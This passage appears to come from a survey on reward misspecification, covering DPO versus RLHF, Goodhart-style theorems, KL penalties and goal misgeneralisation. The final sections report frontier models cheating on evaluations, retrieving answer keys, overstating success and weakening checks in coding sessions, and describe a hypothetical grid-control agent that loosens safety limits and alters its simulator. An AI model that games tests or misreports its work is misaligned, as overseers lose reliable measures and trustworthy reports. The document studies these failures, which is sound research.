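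| | Good answer | Best answer | Poor answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| After RLHF | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

DPO makes the model worse than it was before training, while RLHF improves it. The language model has the same limitation in both cases, but RLHF selects the policy with the highest reward, whereas DPO selects the policy that best reproduces the comparisons. If most of the comparisons had been between the good answer and the best one, DPO would also have improved the model.

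The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the score of each answer in the training data. These numbers can account for differences in reward that the language model can't express, so those differences no longer distort its parameters. A penalty limits the numbers to adjustments that wouldn't change the result of RLHF.

Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on a general preference dataset and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap. AuxDPO's gains over DPO are large, but they don't show that misspecification held DPO back. The theory behind their method applies only to small changes from the starting model, and AuxDPO's extra numbers may have helped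 in some other way.

A poor starting model is a separate problem. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that DPO rewards a model for favouring the preferred answer more than the starting model did, even if it still favours the rejected one. Suppose the starting model gives the preferred answer 1% of the time and the rejected one 99%. If the scores differ by 1 and $\tau$ is 0.5, training raises the odds of the preferred answer by a factor of 7.4, but the trained model still gives it only 7% of the time.

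Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases, but by their own equations the two methods have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the language model can represent any policy. RLHF would also stop at 7%, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model outweighs the gain in reward. The problem is in the objective that both methods share. To fix it, Yang and colleagues add a constraint that pushes the model to give the preferred answer more often than the rejected one.

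### When no scores fit

A larger language model could remove the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not every problem with scores. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study preferences that no set of scores can represent. Write $f(a,b)$ for the log-odds that raters choose $a$ over $b$. If these are differences between scores, they must cancel out around any three answers:

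$$f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) = 0.$$

Wills and colleagues prove the converse, so the Bradley–Terry model is correct exactly when this sum is zero for every three answers. They call the average of the squared sum the "triangle-curl".

Circular preferences fail this test, but so can preferences with a clear order. Suppose raters choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. The first two results each imply a score gap of 1, so A should score 2 more than C and win 88% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the three in the right order but predict 66% for the first two pairs and 80% for the third, when the actual rate is 73% for all three.

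Wills and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on how extreme the preferences are, the smallest achievable excess loss is at least proportional to the triangle-curl. More data and a larger model reduce the other sources of error but not this one. The test also applies to the reward models in RLHF, since they too give each answer a single score. A model that predicted the result of each comparison directly, without scores, could avoid the error, but developers would then need another way to decide which answer is best overall.

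### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these methods assume that raters' preferences are the right thing to learn. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) reject this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that a preference is a poor summary of the values behind it, because it shows which answer someone chose but not whether the reason was kindness, honesty or convenience. They also argue that a rational person's values may not all be measurable on a single scale. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards.

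One reply is that comparisons don't have to measure raters' personal tastes. Developers can write down the standards for an assistant and ask raters which answer meets them better. Lang and colleagues give a similar justification for assigning their rater a single fixed reward function, noting that a written constitution or specification may guide the rater's choices. This answers much of the objection about what AI systems should aim for. It doesn't make the comparisons reliable, because raters can interpret the same standard differently or fail to notice when an answer violates it.

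The reply also doesn't cover values that can't be measured on one scale. Raters might split evenly between a kind answer and a blunt but more informative one. If someone then corrected a spelling mistake in the kind answer, raters might choose the corrected version over the original 95% of the time, but would still split evenly between it and the blunt answer. Philosophers use cases like this to argue that two options can be incomparable rather than equally good.

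The Bradley–Terry model can't represent these choices. Since both versions of the kind answer tie with the blunt one, all three should have the same score, but the 95% implies that the two versions' scores differ by 2.9. Written standards could solve this by specifying when bluntness matters more than kindness. If they don't, the reward model will still score both answers on one scale, and the language model will learn a trade-off between bluntness and kindness that nobody chose.

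## When optimising a wrong objective harms the true one

Optimising a proxy reward often helps at first, because the easy improvements tend to raise both the proxy and the true reward. With further optimisation, the true reward may keep rising, level off or collapse. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is not always true, and theorists have tried to work out when it is.

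### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. If $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the expected returns of policy $\pi$, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

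In the paper's main example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because if one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Rewarding every room equally is safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3. The proxy then ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5.

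Even the safe proxies become hackable if the robot can act at random. One of them rewards only cleaning the attic and the bedroom. Cleaning just the kitchen scores 0 on this proxy but earns a true reward of 1. Cleaning just the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally.

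The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Small changes to a random policy can shift these frequencies in every direction that the environment allows. Unless exactly the same shifts raise the return under both reward functions, some shift will raise one return and lower the other. The theorem still holds if we exclude bad policies, keeping only those within any fixed distance of the best one, or if we exclude very random policies.

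If there are only finitely many policies, small shifts aren't available, and every reward function has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this also requires the policies' action frequencies not to lie on a single line. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a designer's own proxy is unhackable.

A hackable proxy can be harmless. If the kitchen is worth 3, the robot that gets equal rewards for all three rooms has a hackable proxy, but maximising it still means cleaning the whole house, as the owner wants. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies differently from the true reward, even if training would never lead from the better policy to the worse. As Skalse and colleagues say, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it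 hardly matters that the proxy would give too little reward for doing so. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard far too strict for a definition of reward hacking.

An agent with the right reward function can have a similar problem if its model of the world is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment, and proves that over all stochastic policies every wrong model is exploitable, apart from trivial and equivalent ones. It also gives a limit within which planning is safe. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model's transition probabilities are off by at most $\delta$ (in total variation distance). The model and the environment can't disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each if the effective planning horizon,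 $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

This is 11 steps with $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of 1%, and 101 steps with the same $\varepsilon$ and an error of 0.01%. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

### Missing features and shared resources

The cleaning robot's hackable proxy does harm once the robot has to choose, for instance if its battery lasts long enough for the kitchen or the other two rooms but not for all three. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this kind of trade-off into a general argument with four premises:

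1. The proxy leaves out at least one feature of the world that people value.
2. All the features compete for limited resources, so raising one far enough means lowering another.
3. The agent optimises the proxy as far as it can.
4. Extra amounts of a feature bring less and less value for the resources they use, and at least one omitted feature can fall very low.

The first three premises imply that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the agent could convert some of it into something the proxy counts.

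The fourth premise determines how much this matters. Suppose that two features share ten units of a resource, so that $x_1 + x_2 = 10$, and the proxy counts only $x_1$. Starting from an even split, the agent moves everything to $x_1$:

| True value | Even split | Everything in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 10 | 10 |
| $\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ | 4.47 | 3.16 |
| $\ln x_1 + \ln x_2$ | 3.22 | Falls without limit |

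The proxy and the agent's behaviour are the same in every row, but the harm ranges from zero to unlimited. In the first row, one feature fully makes up for the other. In the second, losing all of $x_2$ lowers the true objective by a finite amount, so the total loss is at most 29%. In the third, each halving of $x_2$ lowers the true objective by another 0.69, and the agent can keep halving it indefinitely.

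Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited harm. The condition is that, for every $u$, the set of physically possible states worth at least $u$ is closed and bounded. If it is met, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Roughly, the condition means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable.

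"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers want to maximise the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these amounts can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible sum is 20, with each amount at 5. If the website instead maximises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, equally weighted, those two rise to 7.07 each, the other two fall to zero, and the sum of all four falls to 14.1.

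Optimising the same proxy can raise the true value before lowering it. In the square-root case, an agent that starts with $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 8$ raises the true value from 4.24 to 4.47 as it moves to an even split. The value then falls, returning to 4.24 when $x_1$ reaches 8. The owner is worse off than at the start only if $x_1$ rises further.

This suggests changing the proxy regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the designer can guarantee improvement by rewarding whichever features currently bring the most value for the resources they use, then choosing again after a short time. In the example, the designer would reward $x_1$ until the split is even and then stop. The guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up, and lets the designer change its objective. Without the first condition, the agent could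 destroy any amount of $x_2$ for a tiny gain in $x_1$.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth objects in a recent review that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies with missing features. A proxy could also count every feature but weigh them too simply, and Cross and colleagues show that this can be just as bad. If the possible states are bounded, then for any state in which no feature can increase without another decreasing, optimising some proxy that increases with every feature leads to that state.

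In the two-resource example, every split of the ten units is such a state. A proxy of $1.01x_1 + x_2$ includes both features and gets their relative weight wrong by only 1%, but an agent that maximises it still moves everything to $x_1$. The harm comes mainly from treating the features as interchangeable when they aren't. A proxy of $1.01\sqrt{x_1} + \sqrt{x_2}$ has the same error in its weight but leads to $x_1 = 5.05$, with almost no loss. Even doubling the weight on $\sqrt{x_1}$ leads to a split of 8 and 2, for a loss of 5%. In this example, a designer gains more from getting the curvature right than from getting the weights right.

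Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that are right almost everywhere. In one example, an agent sets two railway switches. The four settings are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people, and the last is worth 0 because it makes two trains collide. If a proxy scores the first three correctly but gives the collision a 1, an agent optimising it will cause the collision. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so a proxy could be wrong about fewer than one in a million and still lead the agent to choose the worst. If the states form a continuous space, no standard of accuracy short of perfection rules this out, because an otherwise excellent proxy could have an extremely narrow spike at the worst state.

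These theorems show what could happen. The proxy with the spike is contrived, like the person Hong and colleagues invented to defeat a nearly correct behavioural model, and Cross and colleagues call it "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely training is to produce such a proxy would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce, which the theorems don't include.

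### Stopping in time

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), why optimisation can help and then harm. A robot has up to ten hours to divide between two rooms. Its proxy reward is $2x_1 + x_2$ and the true reward is $x_1 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the hours it spends on the first and second rooms. If the robot starts from zero hours, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours in the first room for each hour in the second. This also raises the true reward, which reaches 13.3 when the robot has used all ten hours, about 6.7 in the first room and 3.3 in the second. From there, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving hours from the second room to the first, which lowers the true reward until it reaches 10 with all ten hours in the first room.

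The limit on hours forced the robot to change direction, even though the rewards stayed the same. The same thing happens in any MDP, because returns are weighted sums of action frequencies and the possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides. Moving in the proxy's direction increases the true reward whenever the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90°. But once the path hits a side and turns, continuing along it may reduce the true reward.

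If a designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, it is safe to continue while the path is within $90° - \theta$ of the proxy's direction. In the example, $\theta$ is 37°, so the limit is 53°. The path turns by 72° when the hours run out, which exceeds the limit, so the designer should stop there. The rule prevents any decline in the true reward, but it leaves the robot at 13.3 when the best possible result is 20. It also requires the designer to have some idea of how wrong the proxy is.

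### Low average error and the KL penalty

Developers of language models limit optimisation differently, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that a model gives ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good answers 10% of the time and harmful answers 0.1% of the time, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −10. A reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, so it is wrong only about the harmful ones. On the model's own answers its average error is 0.012, which would look excellent in a test. Training with a penalty of size $\tau$ multiplies the odds of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score relative to an ordinary answer:

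| Penalty $\tau$ | Good answers | Harmful answers | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 | −2.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 | −9.95 |

A strong penalty makes the model nearly twice as useful, but with a weak one it almost always gives harmful answers. The average score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the score would not notice the harm.

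*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) calls this an error–regret mismatch. It proves that a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but also that for any fixed error there are data distributions for which the resulting policy can be very bad, even with a penalty like this one. This is because the average error can be low even when the error on rare answers is large. If the average error is $\epsilon$ and the rarest answer makes up a share $d$ of the data, the score of that answer could be off by as much as $\epsilon/d$. In the example this is 0.012/0.001, or 12, which is exactly how far off the harmful answers are. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest one's share is practically zero, which makes the guarantee useless.

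Optimisation also tends to find these errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable. They add that a score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. Training then gives the model no incentive to produce the valid proof, and some incentive to avoid it if it is harder to produce.

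### Errors with heavy tails

A developer could fix the model in the table by raising the penalty, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) identifies a case in which no penalty of this kind is enough.

We can model an answer's score as its true reward plus an independent error. If both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same spread, answers that score 4 have an average true reward of 2. Higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so more optimisation keeps helping. If only the error has a heavy tail, enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. An enormous score is then almost certainly due to an enormous error, and the answer's true reward is about average.

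The KL penalty does little to stop a model from favouring such answers. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A model could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise pick an answer with an error of over a million. This would raise its average score by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.02. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 could raise the average error by at most 0.2. With the heavy tail, some change to the model always raises the score by more than the penalty, however large $\tau$ is.

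"Catastrophic" may be the wrong word for this result, since the model is almost exactly as useful as it was before training. Optimisation does real harm only if the answers with the largest errors are bad ones. Kwa and colleagues also tested open reward models and found their errors consistent with light tails, although they warn that other sources of reward may differ.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a different penalty. They start from a reference policy, such as the model before training, and count a proxy as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on what that policy does. Reward hacking then means doing better than the reference policy on the proxy and worse on the true reward. To see when this can happen, rescale both rewards so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. If a new policy raises the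 average proxy reward by $b$, the average true reward changes by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(b - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared proportional change in how often each event occurs. The proxy consists of a part that follows the true reward and an unrelated part, and a policy can't raise the unrelated part by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

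With a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation and has a $\chi^2$ of 1 must raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the policy may have reduced the true reward.

A $\chi^2$ penalty discourages a model from exploiting rare answers much more strongly than a KL penalty does. For the model in the table, giving only harmful answers has a KL divergence of 6.9 but a $\chi^2$ of 999. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence is about 0.02, but $\chi^2$ is about a million. However, the $\chi^2$ penalty applies equally to answers that are rare because they are unusually good.

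### How much a designer would have to specify

All these results start from a particular error in the proxy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask instead how much information a designer would have to supply for a proxy to be safe. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises the proxy. They compare two ways of being uninformed:

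- An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes achieves little and does little harm. A robot with an untrained neural network just falls over.
- A highly capable agent with an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that destroy most of what people value.

The paper assumes that the second is much worse, and treats performance below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two as catastrophic. Let $\bar V$ be the average true reward from optimising the best objective that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes, and $\bar\sigma$ its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The main theorem then says that a safe proxy must contain at least

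$$\frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

bits of information about the true reward, where the divergence is between two coins with these chances of heads. The $1/p$ comes from the designer's ignorance of what will be possible. Describing one safe outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it, so the designer has to describe roughly $1/p$ of them.

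With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and a $p$ of one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is large but not obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that specifying one outcome takes terabytes. A full description might well be that long, but the designer only needs to pick out a safe outcome. If one outcome in a thousand were safe, this would take about ten bits.

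The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the agent learns nothing about the next blackout from learning that one blackout is bad. This is plainly false of human values. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and replaces $p$ with the chance of reaching a whole group. The paper argues that this chance may be just as small, but only by assuming that if one outcome in a group is unreachable, all the others are too. A group as broad as "the power stays on and nobody gets hurt" would be reachable in most environments, so the bound would be small.

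Despite these objections, the paper makes a useful point about patching. It describes a hypothetical coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Its designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but a capable agent has more tricks available than anyone can list beforehand.

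### What counts as a catastrophe

Skalse and colleagues' definition doesn't distinguish a slightly worse policy from a disaster, and Cross and colleagues reserve "catastrophic" for the worst possible result, which only a malicious agent would aim for. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale between two other points. The *baseline value* $V^\varnothing$ is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^\perp$ is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, which they define formally using the shortest computer program that describes one. Performance is $\eta$-catastrophic if it is no better than

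$$\eta V^\perp + (1-\eta)V^\varnothing.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase performs just below the baseline, while an agent that undoes everything people have built performs at about the orthogonal value. In the paper's numerical example, a person has been steering the state of a 48 × 48 grid towards a place they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance below 3.9 is at least 0.5-catastrophic.

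The new definition no longer relies, as the earlier paper did, on what an agent with an unrelated goal would do. Marklund and colleagues now consider that approach problematic because it depends on facts about the environment that are far from obvious. However, the new definition judges a design by its expected value, so a large gain can hide a disaster. In the grid example, a design with a 10% chance of ending at 0 and a 90% chance of reaching 9 has an expected value of 8.1. This is above the baseline, so the design isn't catastrophic to any degree under the definition.

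### Whether limited optimisation is enough

There are good reasons to think that a wrong objective does little harm if it is a good proxy for the true one and nobody optimises it too hard. Small steps in the direction of a positively correlated proxy raise the true reward, regular changes of proxy can keep an agent on course, and the theorems about nearly perfect proxies depend on unlimited optimisation. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove "Goldilocks' law", which states that however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of KL-limited optimisation do better than an uninformed agent, as long as the uninformed policies aren't all equally good. Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care.

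It is hard to know when to stop optimising. In the language model example, the best of the penalties shown is 1 and a penalty of 0.25 is disastrous, but the developer can't tell this from the reward model's scores. The developer needs an independent measure of the true reward, such as careful human checks of a sample of answers. With a penalty of 0.5, about one answer in 31 is harmful, so checking a few hundred would probably reveal the problem, if the checkers can recognise a harmful answer.

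Limits on optimisation also limit what an agent can achieve. No existing policy produces a cure for cancer, for example, so a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour would discourage an agent from finding one as well as from exploiting loopholes in its objective. Such limits therefore work best for tasks where modest improvements on current behaviour are enough and mistakes are easy to spot, and least well for the tasks that people most want very capable systems to do.

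## Experiments in which trained agents pursued unintended goals

An agent that competently does the wrong thing may have had a wrong reward in training, may have learned a wrong goal from a right reward, or may hold a false belief about its situation. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the names for reward hacking and ideas close to it, but the two have different remedies. Experimenters can often tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time:

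| What went wrong | Correct the reward and retrain | Vary the situation | Tell the agent the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | The behaviour should stop | It persists wherever the loophole does | It persists |
| Right reward, wrong goal | There is nothing to correct | The agent follows a cue from training and ignores the real goal | It persists |
| Wrong belief | It may persist | The harm disappears where the belief is true | It should stop |

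None of these tests fully isolates a single factor. Retraining changes the agent's experiences as well as its rewards, and a fact in a prompt can also act as an instruction.

### Agents with a wrong reward

In older experiments, researchers usually made the reward wrong on purpose. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested how the harm from a wrong reward depends on an agent's ability. The researchers used nine wrong rewards across four simulated tasks: directing self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID-19 restrictions, controlling a diabetic patient's blood sugar and playing an Atari game. They made agents more capable by enlarging their networks, training them for longer, or giving them finer control or more accurate observations. For five of the nine wrong rewards, more capable agents scored higher on the wrong reward but lower on the true one,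 and in four of those cases the true reward fell abruptly.

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop a car on the slip road, so that the motorway flowed freely and the cars behind never got on. Tests on the smaller networks would not have revealed this behaviour. It scores well because the cars already on the motorway can go faster. Suppose 20 cars average 10 metres per second when they all merge. If two stay on the slip road and the other 18 speed up to 15, the average rises to 13.5, although two journeys never end.

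In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a language model's true score changes as the model is optimised against a proxy. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled about 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

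Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In one method, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best. The other is reinforcement learning. The gains in gold score closely fitted

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{and} \quad d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \ln d)$$

respectively, with constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. If the best of 100 gave the highest gold score, it would therefore take about 5 million answers to lose the whole gain. Under reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the best distance.

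Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not clearly help, because at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was about the same with or without it. The penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold model defines what counts as a good answer in this experiment, so the proxy was certainly at fault, though the gold model only imitates human judgement.

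*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small experiment in which a simulated robot on a 5 × 5 grid can carry four pieces of dirt to a bin or hide them under rugs. It earns reward from a cheap sensor either way. An agent trained on the sensor's reading scored 23 out of a possible 24 points without delivering any dirt to the bin.

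Osei then penalised the agent for each piece of dirt that it hid or was still holding at the end. In this grid, a penalty of one point per piece would make the sensor's reward exactly equal to the true reward, so the two-point penalty that Osei used removes the loophole. The retrained agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

Besides receiving the penalty, the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each batch of its training data. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent slipped back towards delivering nothing despite the penalty. Hiding dirt takes one action, while delivering it takes a long sequence that an agent rarely finds by chance. A corrected reward can therefore fail to produce the right behaviour if the agent never comes across that behaviour. Osei trained the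 agents on only one layout, so the experiment doesn't show whether this holds in others.

### Agents with a right reward and a wrong goal

The coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* varied the training levels but kept the reward function the same. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in about 2% of the levels, agents became much less likely to ignore it and run to the end, so the fault lay in the choice of levels. In another test, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

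Training can't favour the right goal over a wrong one if both always earn the same reward. In such cases, known as underdetermination, something other than the reward determines which goal the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) investigated which factors matter. They trained agents to find one object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. "Go to crosses", "go to red things" and "go to any object" all earn full reward in these mazes.

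The objects came in four shapes and three colours, which gave 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, for 108 agents in all. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including unfamiliar shapes and a new colour, with 100 mazes per pair.

The agents' choices in these new mazes were largely predictable. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects using a Boltzmann model of the agent's choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually affected the choices more than colour did, unlike in the choice between the line and the gem. Crosses were the most influential shape.

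Agents also kept goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when those goals no longer brought any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that first learned to find red crosses and then black crosses would come to care strongly about crosses and little about black. This makes sense because an agent that already heads for crosses collects the second reward without learning anything about colour. Swapping the order of two such goals could substantially change what an agent ended up pursuing.

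Brown and Young call their subject goal generalisation because the training reward doesn't determine which of two unfamiliar objects is the right choice. Varying the situation also doesn't show whether an agent has a wrong goal or a wrong belief. The agent that runs past the coin could have the goal of reaching the end of the level, or it could have the goal of getting reward and a mistaken "belief" that reward comes from reaching the end. These agents see only pixels and can't understand a correction, so researchers can't tell them the facts and see whether their behaviour changes.

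Researchers sometimes classify such cases as reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), for example, applies the term to a 2018 study in which models diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays. The models had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. But if the diagnoses in the training data were right, this case is closer to the coin experiment than to the traffic experiment, because training on scans from more varied hospitals would help and a better definition of a correct diagnosis would not.

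### Cheating by frontier models

The causes are harder to separate in commercial language models, because outsiders can't change the reward and retrain the model. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model gets no reward for its score in an evaluation. METR regards cheating in evaluations as a sign of what the model learned in training, where cheating presumably earned reward.

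METR found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. The rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could see the full scoring code, which could have drawn its attention to loopholes, or because those tasks were harder.

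To test whether o3 had misunderstood what people wanted, METR added different instructions to one task and ran it 20 times with each. Rogero's report gives the results:

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

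Each row has only 20 runs, so chance could easily produce differences this large. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intentions, o3 answered no all ten times. A false belief about what the user wanted is therefore a poor explanation in that case. METR allows that o3 may have seen the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome, and on some other tasks o3 consistently said that the user wanted it to cheat.

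A false belief clearly contributed to o3's behavior in one group of runs on a programming task. The model often assumed that the correct answers were stored somewhere it could reach and wrote code to read them, but no such answers existed. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit might have come from successful cheating in training, but noted that it is debatable whether trying to read nonexistent answers is cheating. Telling the model that no answers were available would have shown whether it gave up or looked for another loophole.

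By 2026, AI models cheated often enough to make some measurements of their abilities unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

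According to Rogero, Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own model, Claude Opus 4.6. In 18 runs of a web-search test, the model worked out which test it was taking and tried to recover the answer key, and it succeeded twice. The software company Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The behaviour also occurs outside tests. The research organisation Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases in which models overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work.

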